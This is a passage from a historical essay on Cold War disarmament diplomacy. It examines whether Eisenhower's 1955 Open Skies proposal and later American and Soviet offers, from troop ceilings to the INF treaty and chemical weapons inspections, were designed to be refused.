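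The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Eisenhower's account of the exchange a week later. He said Khrushchev had called the proposal impractical and "primarily a propaganda move", and had asked him to accept the inspection plan that Moscow had put forward on 10 May. Eisenhower said he had offered to accept the Soviet plan if the Soviets accepted his, and that Khrushchev made no reply and "ran out".

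Neither the accusation of propaganda nor the offer of a swap appears in Bohlen's note. Eisenhower may have been remembering another part of the evening, or he may have embellished the story. The offer of a swap is easier to believe than the rest because he repeated it in writing. In a letter of 11 October 1955, he told Bulganin that the United States would accept the Soviet proposal for ground control teams alongside the flights, according to a chronology of American disarmament offers in the online nuclear archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation.

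The day after the buffet, according to the minutes, Khrushchev told a group that included Eisenhower that some people at conferences always made proposals they knew others would turn down, only for propaganda advantage. Seven years later, Spanier and Nogee gave this argument its name, the gamesmanship thesis. Eisenhower looked Khrushchev in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal." Khrushchev replied that he had not meant the president.

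The dare is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Khrushchev had already refused and someone who was bluffing could have issued it at little risk. Eisenhower's comment to the Council is better evidence. He thought the two incidents had revealed a difference among the Soviet delegates, some of whom seemed to have taken the proposal seriously, so he evidently did not yet regard a Soviet refusal as final.

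Dulles told the same meeting that Eisenhower had convinced the conference that the plan was not a mere propaganda move. He urged the government not to follow it up "as if it were a propaganda stunt", and suggested sending Moscow a detailed note and then waiting at least a month before criticising the Soviets for not accepting. He may have wanted to give Moscow time to come round, or to make the eventual criticism seem fair. Earlier in his report he had been pleased that the delegation had kept a ban on the bomb out of the conference's final instructions "without public notice", which gave Washington time to prepare public opinion.

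Eisenhower thought the Soviet plan for inspectors at ports and airfields was impractical because it would need so many people, but he wanted to keep pushing the American proposal "even to the extent of accepting some of the Soviet inspection proposals if necessary".

Over the following year, Washington eased its terms for the flights. The table is based on the chronology and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956), a long article in a journal for Air Force supporters.

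| Period | American terms | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 1955 | Blueprints and flights over the two countries, before any cuts in arms | Bulganin: the two countries are too large for photographs to reveal everything, and the plan omits forces stationed elsewhere |
| Autumn 1955 | Overseas bases included; Soviet ground posts accepted if the flights go ahead | Molotov: aerial photography can be considered in the "final stage" of disarmament |
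| Spring 1956 | American forces to fall to 2.5 million men, with some limits on nuclear weapons | Aerial photography can be considered at some unspecified stage |
| Summer 1956 | Flights may accompany disarmament instead of preceding it, and may start with a small area | Gromyko: the "notorious" flights have no relation to disarmament |

A government that wanted Moscow to refuse would have had no reason to meet Bulganin's objection about foreign bases or to drop its demand that the flights come first. The spring offer is harder to interpret, because Washington had by then shelved its earlier disarmament positions, including the troop ceilings that Moscow had accepted in May 1955. It was therefore asking for the flights on easier terms but offering less disarmament in return.

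The plan was also losing the contest for opinion, which gave Washington another motive to soften it. The magazine's article says the plan had "boomeranged". Britain and France wanted arms cuts and disliked anything resembling inspection without disarmament. By December 1955 the General Assembly had praised the idea but also asked for feasible disarmament measures. Jules Moch, the French delegate, publicly belittled aerial inspection the following summer.

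### What American target planners stood to gain

Khrushchev's remark about intelligence services was accurate, though the benefit would have gone mostly to the American one. The historian Marc Trachtenberg explains why in *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, an appendix to his history of the early Cold War. Eisenhower's defence policy assumed that in a war the United States might have to use nuclear weapons first. That first strike would have to destroy enough of the Soviet nuclear force to prevent large-scale retaliation. Planners could target only the bases they had located, and bombers from a single overlooked airfield might be able to retaliate.

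American planners knew little about where those bases were. According to the 1956 article, reconnaissance aircraft could not fly far past the Soviet border without being shot down, and camera balloons drifted with the wind. Regular flights would have shown new airfields and missile sites and, by the article's account, secret atomic factories too, because radiation marks photographic plates. The photographs would also have shown Soviet labour camps, and Washington could have used those images in its own propaganda.

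Soviet intelligence needed the flights much less. Anyone could photograph about 99 per cent of the United States by hiring a private aeroplane, and according to the article the Russians had certainly done so. John Eisenhower said the plan would have given Washington the kind of information about the Soviet Union that Moscow could get about the United States "from the phone book". By the autumn of 1955 Soviet spokesmen were complaining that the flights would simply provide the American Air Force with targets, and the photographs could indeed serve that purpose.

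In return for allowing the flights, the Soviet Union was supposed to gain safety from surprise attack. But General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, said he could mount a surprise attack on Russia "no matter how much overflight was going on", according to a record of a September 1955 telephone call quoted by Trachtenberg. If LeMay was right, the Soviet Union would have exposed its airfields and gained little warning of an attack.

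Khrushchev's son Sergei, writing in American Heritage, attributed the Soviet refusal at Geneva to fear that the West would discover how weak the country was, a fear his father also described in retirement. Aerial photographs would have revealed that weakness quickly.

The United States was already working on another way to photograph Soviet territory. In November 1954 Eisenhower had approved the building of the U-2, a spy plane meant to fly above the reach of Soviet fighters, and it began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. The U-2 program made a Soviet refusal at Geneva easier to accept. But in July 1955 the plane had not yet flown, nobody knew how long it would stay out of reach, and each flight over Soviet territory would break international law. With Soviet consent, the United States could have taken the same photographs legally for as long as the agreement lasted. Eisenhower later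 took these risks to get the photographs, which suggests that he valued them highly.

### Trachtenberg, Appleby and the propaganda historians

Trachtenberg argues that serious nuclear arms control was out of reach throughout Eisenhower's presidency, because American strategy depended on superiority and Moscow would sign nothing that left it inferior. American officials understood this, so they had little interest in terms that the Soviets might accept, and they kept up what he calls a "charade" to avoid offending world opinion. He regards two major offers, Open Skies and a halt in the production of fissile material, as "admittedly very one-sided". The production halt would have preserved the American lead.

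He quotes Eisenhower as saying that the point of the plan was to propose something "that we can do in our own advantage", and that the photographic flights "would undoubtedly benefit us more than the Russians". His note cites four meetings for these remarks and for the expectation of refusal, without showing which meeting supports which. Three are the breakfast of 20 July 1955, a conversation between Dulles and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, in May 1957, and a Council meeting in February 1960. He dates the fourth, a meeting of Eisenhower, Dulles and others, to 20 July 1957. The year must be a slip, because the page he cites falls between the breakfast and the buffet in the published papers of the 1955 summit, which fits the delegation's evening meeting. If that is the meeting he meant, Eisenhower may well have said, the night before he offered the flights, that they would favour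 the United States.

Trachtenberg persuasively uses the one-sidedness to explain why officials expected a refusal, but it also gave them a reason to welcome acceptance. The photographs would not have limited American weapons, and they would have helped the strategy that he says the government was determined to protect. The halt in fissile production is a little different, since Soviet acceptance would at least have constrained the United States.

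His evidence on Dulles is stronger. He cites more than half a dozen meetings and memoranda from 1954 to 1958 to support his conclusion that Dulles saw arms control as essentially an exercise in public relations. Dulles's plea against a "stunt" is consistent with this, since a careful publicist would have given the same advice, as the Psychological Strategy Board's staff did in 1952.

Trachtenberg calls Charles Appleby's dissertation, *Eisenhower and Arms Control, 1953–1961: A Balance of Risks* (1987), the best study of the subject, and says that Appleby takes the policy much more seriously than he does. They disagree largely about how much weight to give Eisenhower's statements about the arms race. Trachtenberg acknowledges that Eisenhower often spoke of ending it, but discounts these remarks because the strategy of superiority ruled out an agreement.

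Some of these remarks came in secret meetings, where Eisenhower gained nothing by sounding peaceful. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) records him saying on 26 January that the country was piling up armaments because "we do not know what else to do", and that they would never provide for its ultimate safety. He also told his advisers that there should be no defeatism about disarmament. A president can believe this and still approve a strategy that obstructs disarmament, so these remarks show that he sincerely wanted it but not that he would have made sacrifices for it.

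Kenneth Osgood's *Total Cold War* (2006) describes how Eisenhower's government planned much of its diplomacy with an eye to opinion at home and abroad, and treats its disarmament proposals as part of that effort. Documents from around the time of the Open Skies offer support this reading. Rockefeller wrote his booklet on psychological strategy ten days before the offer. On 16 August, less than four weeks after it, he invited twelve people to work on the study that became *Psychological Aspects of United States Strategy* (1955). These papers show that Washington expected to gain in the contest for opinion whether or not Moscow accepted. They do not show whether Eisenhower would have been disappointed if Moscow had accepted.

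*Open Skies*, an article on the plan's later revival, describes the 1955 offer as a test of whether Moscow was serious about disarmament and, if the plan succeeded, a way to lift Soviet secrecy. Such a test is useful to the proposer whatever the result, but this one was not very fair, because Moscow could have been serious about disarmament and still refused to show its airfields to the country whose bombers would attack them in a war.

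### The remark about knowing they would refuse

The most damaging evidence against Eisenhower is a remark he is supposed to have made later. History.com's *President Eisenhower presents his “Open Skies” plan* (2009) reports that he was quoted as saying he knew the Soviets would never accept, but thought their rejection would make them look like the main obstacle to an agreement. It paraphrases the remark and gives no date or source. The page is also wrong on a related point, saying that the government approved the U-2 only after the Soviets refused.

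Even if the report is accurate, the remark is hindsight. When Eisenhower spoke to the Council on 28 July 1955, he did not sound as if he had always known the answer, because he was still looking for signs of disagreement among the Soviet delegates. By January he shared Dulles's pessimism about the Soviet reaction to the wider plan that Stassen had built on the Geneva offer. After years of refusals, he could easily have remembered being certain from the start. The remark would also show only that he expected a refusal and saw a use for it. He had told Eden and Macmillan that he would lose nothing if the Soviets accepted.

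### What Washington would have done with a yes

The Council meeting of January 1956 best shows what Moscow would have received in return. Stassen called the Geneva offer the "foundation stone" of his recommendations. Under his plan, the United States would cut its forces from 2.8 million to 2.5 million men in the first year of flights, if the Soviets made similar cuts, and might reduce its defence budget by 5 per cent. Perhaps two years after Soviet acceptance, both countries would use all new nuclear material for peaceful purposes. Washington would keep its existing nuclear weapons, go on testing, and make no drastic cuts for about five years.

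In exchange the Soviet bloc would admit thirty to forty thousand inspectors. The Joint Chiefs opposed even the modest troop cuts until the inspection system had been thoroughly "proved out". Dulles predicted that the Soviet Union would "never, never agree", and warned that the world would doubt whether the programme was offered sincerely. He suggested considering a much smaller scheme, in which perhaps a thousand inspectors would watch bombers and missiles while the two sides made deeper cuts. This would have suited Moscow better than Stassen's plan, and it suggests that Dulles cared about more than appearances.

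Stassen asked the Council to approve his plan on several conditions, including that the United States "should have one more chance to take a hard look" before going ahead if the Soviets accepted the American position. Caution was reasonable with such a large, untried system, but the condition also shows that the United States had not yet decided that it wanted the whole deal.

That reservation applied to the full programme of cuts and inspectors, and none of the records of July 1955 contains a similar one about the photographs. Eisenhower would very probably have carried out the exchange of flights, and on the available evidence he would have preferred it to a refusal. A refusal brought a few months of good publicity, but the flights would have provided information that his government was building a secret aircraft to collect. The offer of 21 July was therefore a win-either-way proposal,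 and the evidence does not support the stronger claim that he designed it to be refused. His sincerity is much more doubtful if the offer is judged as a first step towards disarmament. Khrushchev had complained at the buffet that the plan would leave armaments as they were. Under the terms Stassen proposed six months later, Washington would have had its photographs for a year before giving up about one soldier in nine, and it would have kept all its bombs.

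## What did each side do when the other accepted its terms?

Khrushchev refused the Open Skies flights, so historians can only infer from Eisenhower's private remarks what he would have done if Moscow had accepted. On several other occasions, one side accepted much of what the other had publicly demanded. The proposer then had to carry out its offer, change it or withdraw it.

### The troop ceilings of May 1955

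The Soviet plan of 10 May 1955 adopted the troop ceilings that the Western governments had proposed three years earlier. It also matched the Anglo-French plan of June 1954 on many points, according to *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1955-1956*, an official history (Condit 1992). Moscow made a concession on inspection too, proposing that control officials work continuously and have unimpeded access "at all times to all objects of control".

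Moscow had not accepted all the Western terms. The UN Security Council, where it had a veto, would still deal with violators. The Soviet plan, proposed days after West Germany joined NATO, also required foreign troops to leave Germany. Nobody had agreed on what an "object of control" was, so the Soviet promise could have meant a great deal of access or very little. A Western government could reasonably have replied with questions and counter-offers.

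On 26 May, sixteen days after the Soviet offer and eight days after the UN Subcommittee ended its London session, Stassen presented the first results of his review of American policy, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). His first point was that the United States "should no longer propose the elimination of nuclear weapons". He wanted both sides to stop at their existing levels under inspection, which would leave Washington with "our great nuclear capability" for perhaps five or ten years. Eisenhower broadly agreed that a ban would do little to remove the danger. He also worried that if Washington's assumptions leaked, the Russians would treat them as their minimum and press for concessions "we could not envisage".

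This looks like what the earlier worked example predicted a bluffer would do, which is withdraw its terms as acceptance comes nearer. But Stassen had been at work since March, and American officials had begun to doubt the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons even before the Soviet offer. On 4 January Dulles met Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, and Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Major General Herbert Loper, Wilson's assistant for atomic energy, argued that no control plan could account for all the nuclear material already produced. He said the United States would endanger the free nations if it kept calling for elimination. Strauss agreed that nobody could verify complete nuclear disarmament.

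Officials at the same meeting discussed whether to design the American plan so that the Soviet Union would refuse it, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* (1955). Gerard Smith, who advised Dulles on atomic energy, asked whether the committee supported the idea in Loper's paper that the detailed plan should be developed "so as to make it most unacceptable to the Soviet Union". Wilson said he "would not buy such an approach" and wanted a fair plan that both countries could accept. Dulles said that if they did not all sincerely want an effective plan, the question would have to go to the president. Loper explained that the military services thought no disarmament plan would serve American interests unless Soviet intentions changed, but that he did not mean the plan should be insincere or unfair.

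No other American paper discussed here comes as close to the strong claim of the gamesmanship thesis. Smith worked for a rival department and may have put Loper's idea more crudely than Loper had. But Loper did not deny the description, and his explanation shows why an officer might hold such a view. Everyone senior to him rejected it, in a secret meeting where they had no audience to impress. Strauss saw another use for a refusal. He read out a compromise plan drawn up by his commission and observed that if the Soviets rejected it, they would be blamed for the lack of progress.

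Three weeks later the Defense Department sent its formal position to the other two agencies. According to Condit, it held that continuing the arms race was less risky for the United States than any disarmament agreement then available. It expected Moscow to find effective inspection "totally unacceptable". The department still favoured further negotiations because they would expose the true Soviet position to allies and neutral states and keep other Western governments from drifting into a bad agreement. If the department alone had written American policy, its proposals would have met the strictest definition of "designed to be refused", since it preferred no agreement, expected a refusal and thought refusals useful.

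The Joint Chiefs of Staff had held the same opinion for at least a year. In a memorandum to Wilson, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) called it "most unrealistic" to expect any agreement with Moscow that would not seriously harm American security. When asked about Stassen's freeze, they objected on 16 June 1955 that it settled none of the political quarrels between the two blocs, left out China and wrongly assumed that Moscow would accept military inferiority. They also feared that world opinion would keep Washington from leaving a treaty even after serious Soviet violations. On 27 June they raised the same basic objection to a revised version, and Wilson endorsed their views to Eisenhower the next day.

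Eisenhower and Dulles disagreed with them at the Council on 30 June. Dulles said the United States had to make some progress or risk losing its allies and overseas bases. He believed that internal difficulties were pushing the Soviet leaders towards some arms reduction, and that Stassen's plan would respond to this pressure while freezing American atomic superiority. Eisenhower thought the plan could show whether Moscow had changed its position on inspection. With his advisers divided, he put off a decision and asked Stassen to study inspection further.

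Meanwhile, the US government was preparing to withdraw its earlier offers. On 5 August Stassen sent Lodge, the ambassador to the UN, a draft that would give previous American positions "inactive status". In his reply, which the State Department has published, Lodge found the idea satisfactory but was not sure that he knew all the positions concerned, or what would happen to those of Britain, France and Canada. On 25 August Stassen promised the Soviet chargé d'affaires "concrete and practical work" at the coming session in New York, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, August 25, 1955* (1955). Twelve days later he told the Subcommittee that the United States was placing a reservation on the positions on levels of armament that it had taken before the Geneva summit.

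Washington's reservation covered the troop ceilings that Moscow had accepted in May. The difficulty of finding hidden bombs was a good reason to stop proposing their elimination, but it doesn't explain nearly as well why Washington withdrew a limit on soldiers, whom inspectors could count. Some American officials found the withdrawal embarrassing. By the end of the year, Lodge was urging in *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations* that Stassen receive authority to lift the reservation, particularly on cuts in conventional forces.

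### Deadlock

Evangelista used the June memoranda from Wilson and the Chiefs to argue that the United States did not favour an agreement in 1955, although the two sides were close on the main terms. He concluded that they were playing Deadlock, not the Prisoners' Dilemma that arms control theorists usually assume.

Suppose each of two governments can either disarm or go on arming. Let *T* be a government's payoff if it arms while the other disarms, *R* if both disarm, *P* if both arm and *S* if it disarms alone.

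| Game | Order of preference | Example payoffs (*T*, *R*, *P*, *S*) |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' Dilemma | *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* | 5, 3, 1, 0 |
| Deadlock | *T* > *P* > *R* > *S* | 5, 1, 3, 0 |

In a single round both kinds of government arm, whatever the other does. The difference appears when they meet repeatedly. Suppose a government values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, and expects the other side to answer one act of cheating by arming for good. If both disarm, it receives *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − *d*) in total. If it cheats at once, it receives *T* and then *P* for ever after, which is worth *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Disarming is at least as good when

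*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

In the Prisoners' Dilemma above, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, so a government that values the next round at more than half of this one will keep the bargain. In Deadlock it is (5 − 1)/(5 − 3), or 2, and *d* cannot be greater than 1, so the threat of a return to the arms race does not deter a government that prefers the arms race to mutual disarmament.

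Political scientists had recommended tactics such as Tit-for-Tat, in which each side copies the other's last move, and GRIT, in which one side makes a series of small concessions and invites the other to respond. If Washington was in Deadlock, meaning that it preferred no treaty to a treaty, neither tactic could have worked in 1955, and Moscow's large concession led the United States to withdraw because it brought a treaty nearer.

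Evangelista also criticised the assumption that a state is a single actor with one set of preferences, and the American government did not fit it. The Defense Department and the Chiefs were in Deadlock. Wilson rejected the idea of proposing an unacceptable plan in January but told Eisenhower in June that he shared the Chiefs' objections. Stassen wanted an agreement, but not the treaty on the table. Eisenhower and Dulles wanted to negotiate but did not overrule the military. The government could not agree internally to accept the terms, which from the outside looks much the same as a decision to refuse them.

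Stassen was less enthusiastic by the end of the year. After dining with him on 30 December, Dulles noted that Stassen's group had become convinced that substantial disarmament "would not really be in the interest of the United States". They thought it best to hold armaments at about their present level, because the Soviet Union could rearm faster. Dulles, who shared responsibility for disarmament policy with Stassen, replied that if this was the American position, they would have to "think hard about how to present it publicly". The public had by then heard nine years of disarmament offers.

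None of this evidence goes back to 1952, when the West first named the ceilings. The government may have meant them then and changed its mind later. The Soviet Union had since tested a thermonuclear bomb, and NATO had decided in December 1954 to plan on using nuclear weapons early in a European war. A treaty that removed those weapons would have made that strategy impossible. A change of mind would explain the reservation of September 1955 as well as a bluff would.

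In February 1956 the Chiefs came close to regretting the earlier offer. Stassen had asked them about ceilings from 3 million men down to 1 million, and they would endorse only 3 million, which was above the current American strength. They complained that talk of final numbers, even "for purely illustrative purposes", had tended to commit the United States in advance. Washington had described its 1952 proposal as a basis for discussion, and Moscow had now taken the numbers in it seriously.

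### An atomic agency that came into being

In the same summer that Washington suspended its disarmament positions, it was negotiating with Moscow over another offer. In December 1953 Eisenhower had proposed at the UN that governments give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for electricity, medicine and farming. The press called this Atoms for Peace. The speech grew out of a plan to tell the American public about the dangers of the arms race, and C. D. Jackson, Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare, was one of its main drafters. Eisenhower calculated in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

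The proposal therefore had propaganda aims, and its author expected to gain if Moscow accepted. Moscow first answered that governments should promise not to use atomic weapons, and in 1954 it correctly warned that peaceful reactors would produce plutonium, which countries could use in bombs. Washington went ahead with its allies but kept Moscow informed. It gave the Soviet Embassy a draft statute for the agency on 29 July 1955 and a further note on 17 August, according to documents listed in the State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy*.

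Moscow joined the negotiations, and Washington did not back away. An international conference approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in October 1956, and it came into force in July 1957, two years after the Soviet Embassy received the draft. The agency still sends inspectors to civilian nuclear plants.

So planners who care about publicity can still produce an offer that their government will honour. But Eisenhower risked little with this one. The agency never received enough material to reduce either side's stock of weapons, and Washington kept its bombs. Unlike the bluffer in the earlier example, Eisenhower did not have to fear losing a valued weapons programme, because the agency was for peaceful uses.

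### Moscow changes its own terms

For ten years Moscow had insisted that governments deal with nuclear and conventional weapons together. On 27 March 1956 it dropped this demand and proposed an agreement on conventional forces alone, with a nuclear-free zone in central Europe. The Americans meanwhile wanted a higher troop ceiling than the one they had withdrawn. The table shows the proposed ceilings for the three largest armies, mainly from Condit.

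| Date | Source of the figure | Men allowed to each of the three | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1952 | Western governments | 1–1.5 million | Part of a wider disarmament programme |
| May 1955 | Soviet Union | 1–1.5 million by the end of 1957 | Elimination of nuclear weapons; foreign troops out of Germany |
| March 1956 | Soviet Union | 1–1.5 million within three years | No wider nuclear disarmament; control posts ready before the cuts |
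| Spring 1956 | United States | 2.5 million | Inspection in working order first; an end to production of nuclear material for weapons |
| July 1956 | Soviet Union | 2.5 million, as a first stage | Security Council still decides on violations |
| November 1956 | Soviet Union | 1–1.5 million within two years | Destruction of all nuclear weapons |
| January 1957 | United States | 2.5 million, as a first stage | Cuts may begin while inspectors are still moving in |

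Supporters of the gamesmanship thesis can treat the March proposal as a Soviet retreat. Britain and France had offered a plan that kept the elimination of nuclear weapons as its final stage and added both the Open Skies flights and the Soviet control posts. Moscow had demanded a nuclear ban for a decade, and it dropped that demand while two nuclear or nearly nuclear powers were still offering a ban.

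A government trying to provoke a refusal would not have made both of the changes that Moscow made to its plan. Washington no longer supported eliminating nuclear weapons and disliked the Anglo-French draft for including it. By leaving nuclear weapons out, Moscow removed the part of its plan that the Americans could least accept. It also agreed for the first time that the control machinery should be ready before the cuts began, which the West had long demanded. These changes required little sacrifice, though, because Khrushchev was already reducing his army without a treaty and could hope that NATO would do the same.

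In July Moscow also accepted the American figure of 2.5 million for the first stage. Condit judges that the two sides were now closer than ever, though they still disagreed about the Security Council's power over violations. The Americans did not attach another reservation to their figure. In November Eisenhower approved a policy that kept the figure and let small cuts begin while the inspection system was being set up, although in March he had wanted the system to prove itself first. Washington probably behaved differently this time because the higher ceiling required it to give up only about 300,000 men.

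Moscow changed its position next. On 17 November, two weeks after the Soviet army crushed the Hungarian rising and during the Suez crisis, Premier Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower. He had accepted the American number four months earlier, but he now asked again for force ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million and the destruction of all nuclear weapons, both within two years. He knew Washington opposed this demand. He also pointed out that, with British and French troops away in Egypt, the balance in Europe favoured the Soviet army.

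Bulganin's letter fits the pattern of a proposer raising its terms as agreement gets closer, but it also contained a concession. For the first time, Moscow offered to allow aerial photography over a belt of central Europe on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Eisenhower welcomed the offer on 31 December, though he regretted that it fell far short of his own plan. If Moscow had wanted only a refusal, it would not have needed to offer the kind of inspection that Eisenhower himself had championed.

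The other Soviet case usually cited is the walkout of June 1960. The Ten-Nation Committee had met in Geneva since March to discuss Khrushchev's general disarmament plan and a Western alternative. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2, and the Paris summit collapsed two weeks later. On 2 June Moscow revised its plan to have governments destroy missiles, bombers and other means of delivering nuclear weapons in the first stage. This took up part of a Western idea, since French delegates had argued for early control of these weapons. But on 27 June the Soviet delegation and its four allies left the conference, just as the American delegate was about to present new proposals he had brought back from Washington.

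On the face of it, the Soviet walkout supports the view that Khrushchev's plan for abolishing armies was mainly for publicity. A delegation that wanted to know the American terms would have stayed to hear them. Moscow said it left because the West wanted control without disarmament, but it could have made that objection the next day, after reading the new text. Khrushchev took the plan back to the General Assembly in September, where he had a far larger audience.

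The Soviet refusal to go on talking in 1960 is a weaker test of how a side responded to acceptance than the American reservation of 1955. The new American plan did not accept Soviet terms, so Moscow did not have to choose between honouring its offer and dropping it. Khrushchev was also furious about the U-2 spy flights and had little reason to bargain with a president who would leave office in January. He broke off the talks rather than inventing a new condition to avoid a treaty, and his reasons had at least as much to do with the U-2 as with disarmament.

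### The zero option

By the autumn of 1981 the Soviet Union had deployed hundreds of SS-20s, mobile missiles that could reach any capital in western Europe. NATO planned to deploy American Pershing II and cruise missiles in response from 1983. At a National Security Council meeting on 13 October, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger urged Reagan to offer to cancel the American missiles if Moscow scrapped its own. Weinberger said the Soviets "will certainly reject" the offer, but he thought that whichever way they answered, they would be "set back on their heels" and the Americans would be "shown as the White Hats" (*America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze, in the chapter *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*).

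Weinberger expected a refusal and saw a gain either way. NSC 112 had taken the same position thirty years earlier, but Weinberger was surer of the refusal and blunter about the publicity. Reagan made the offer on 18 November. At lunch that day Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, told Nitze that he could not believe the president was serious. Nitze did not think much of the zero option but considered it a good opening position. Alexander Haig, then Secretary of State, later wrote that it was not negotiable.

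The label "joker" fits this offer better than it fits the Baruch Plan, because the offer asked Moscow to destroy deployed missiles in return for Washington giving up missiles that did not yet exist. But that imbalance also meant Washington would have lost little if Moscow had accepted. Acceptance would have removed a serious threat to America's allies and avoided the largest protests in postwar Europe. The main losers would have been officials who wanted the new missiles in Europe anyway, to tie the continent's defence to American nuclear weapons.

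In his diary, Reagan wrote as if he meant the offer. On 7 January 1982, after seeing Nitze, he described the outcome he preferred, writing that even one nuclear missile in Europe was too many. On the question of blame, he wrote that if anyone left the talks "it would have to be the Soviets". Diaries are better evidence than speeches, although presidents write them knowing that historians will read them.

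In the summer of 1982, Nitze proposed a compromise to his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, as they walked in the woods outside Geneva. Washington would give up the Pershing II and limit its cruise missiles in exchange for sharp cuts in the SS-20s. Nitze had exceeded his authority, and neither capital took up the idea. Washington thus rejected a compromise that its own negotiator thought worthwhile, as Baruch had rejected softer terms in 1946. Washington did move a little in 1983, when Reagan offered equal numbers above zero as an interim step. The first American missiles arrived that November, and the Soviet delegation walked out.

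Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and accepted the zero option in stages. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan agreed on no intermediate-range missiles in Europe and a hundred warheads each elsewhere. In February 1987 he stopped making a deal conditional on limits to American missile defence, and that July he agreed to give up the remaining hundred warheads. In *Elusive Equality*, a 2014 dissertation based on American, Soviet and European documents, Vigil describes this as abandoning the pursuit of nuclear equality and making numerous concessions to get the treaty. Gorbachev also dropped Moscow's earlier demand to count British and French nuclear forces on the American side.

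After Moscow accepted Washington's terms, former President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his Secretary of State, criticised them in public. General Bernard Rogers, the retiring NATO commander, thought the treaty would leave Europe exposed to the larger Soviet armies, and the West German government worried about the shorter-range missiles that would remain. When Gorbachev offered to remove most of those as well, NATO governments hesitated for about two months and then agreed.

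Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. Under it the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. The United States had deployed its missiles by then, so accepting meant giving up more than it would have in 1981, but Reagan accepted anyway. Weinberger's forecast that Moscow would reject the proposal held for almost six years, until Moscow accepted. The proposal survived because nobody had designed it to fail if Moscow changed its mind.

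### Inspectors anywhere, at any time

American officials did retreat on inspection in 1987. Early that year their draft treaty called for short-notice access to missile bases and to suspect sites almost anywhere in the other country. Western governments had assumed for forty years that Moscow would refuse such access. But in September 1986 Moscow had agreed to allow inspections of military exercises without a right of refusal, and during 1987 Gorbachev's negotiators agreed in principle to intrusive inspections under the missile treaty.

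By late summer Washington had narrowed its demand. The final treaty gave inspectors access to the bases and plants that each government listed, with a limited number of short-notice visits each year, and stationed them permanently outside one missile factory in each country. They could not demand to enter an unlisted site. The Americans had a sound technical reason for accepting less, because the treaty banned all such missiles worldwide. Any missile that satellites or inspectors found after the deadline would be a violation, and there would be no permitted missiles to count. The consultants of 1946 had applied the same reasoning to national uranium mines.

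They also had a less comfortable reason, which was that if American inspectors could go anywhere in the Soviet Union, Soviet inspectors could go anywhere in the United States, including intelligence facilities and private contractors' factories. Officials had demanded this access for years without having to plan for Soviet inspections at home. The navy resisted inspections of its own weapons for longer. Evangelista noted in 1990 that the navy opposed intrusive checks to distinguish its nuclear cruise missiles from its conventional ones.

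Condit describes how planners in the 1950s met the same difficulty when they turned Open Skies into detailed arrangements. In October 1955 the Joint Chiefs asked for 35,738 military personnel for ground inspection, then doubted the number and sent the plan back to their staff twice, finally asking for a version with no more than a thousand inspectors. The following February they set requirements for a trial zone of at least 20,000 square miles. Of the five areas Stassen had tentatively selected, they judged only one militarily acceptable, a strip running from Mobile, Alabama, nearly to Atlanta. Ground inspectors there would not enter installations, or parts of them, that held missiles, air defences, nuclear weapons, or chemical and biological weapons, so Washington's first detailed offer of access excluded the sites of greatest military interest.

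The chemical weapons talks followed the same course more slowly. In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva that would ban the weapons and let inspectors visit any government-owned or government-controlled site within 24 hours of a request, with no right of refusal. Soviet delegates objected that this would open almost every Soviet factory to inspection, because the state owned them, but exempt private American plants. The objection was fair, and in 1986 Washington extended the rule to private industry. Critics suspected that some American officials supported such strict terms because they expected Moscow to reject them, and because the talks helped persuade Congress to pay for new chemical weapons.

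In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Geneva conference that his government accepted mandatory inspection at short notice with no right of refusal. American enthusiasm faded as intelligence agencies, the military and chemical companies considered what foreign inspectors might see. In July 1991 the United States, with Britain, Australia and Japan, proposed much softer rules. Inspectors would have to wait longer, and the inspected government could keep them out of sensitive buildings if it tried to satisfy them another way.

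The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993, lies between the two versions. A state may not refuse a challenge inspection, but it may cover equipment, restrict access to parts of the site and take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the requested area. The United States ratified the convention in 1997.

In both cases American officials relaxed a demand that Moscow had already accepted. They did not need to do this to win agreement, so they must have found the original demand too burdensome for the United States itself. Either they had not worked out what reciprocal inspection would mean at home, or they had expected Moscow to refuse and so saw no need to. The first seems more likely for most of them, since demanding inspection had been a habit for forty years, but the second is probably true of some who insisted on the word "anywhere" in 1984.

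The two sides nevertheless concluded the treaties. In 1955 Washington had reserved its position on the troop ceilings and offered nothing comparable for months, but in 1987 and 1991 it gave up the excessive part of its demand and kept the rest. Moscow's acceptance was not wholly honest either. While Soviet diplomats were agreeing to inspections, Soviet chemists were secretly developing a new family of nerve agents. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, began to reveal the programme in 1991.

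## What else could explain demands that kept being refused?

American officials retreated from their own inspection demands once Soviet inspectors might use the same rights in the United States. Soviet officials had had similar worries about Western inspectors since 1946. A Western government could therefore have wanted a treaty and still asked for inspections that Moscow had good reason to refuse. Domestic politics and bargaining could also have led to such demands without anyone hoping for a refusal.

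### Inspectors who see too much

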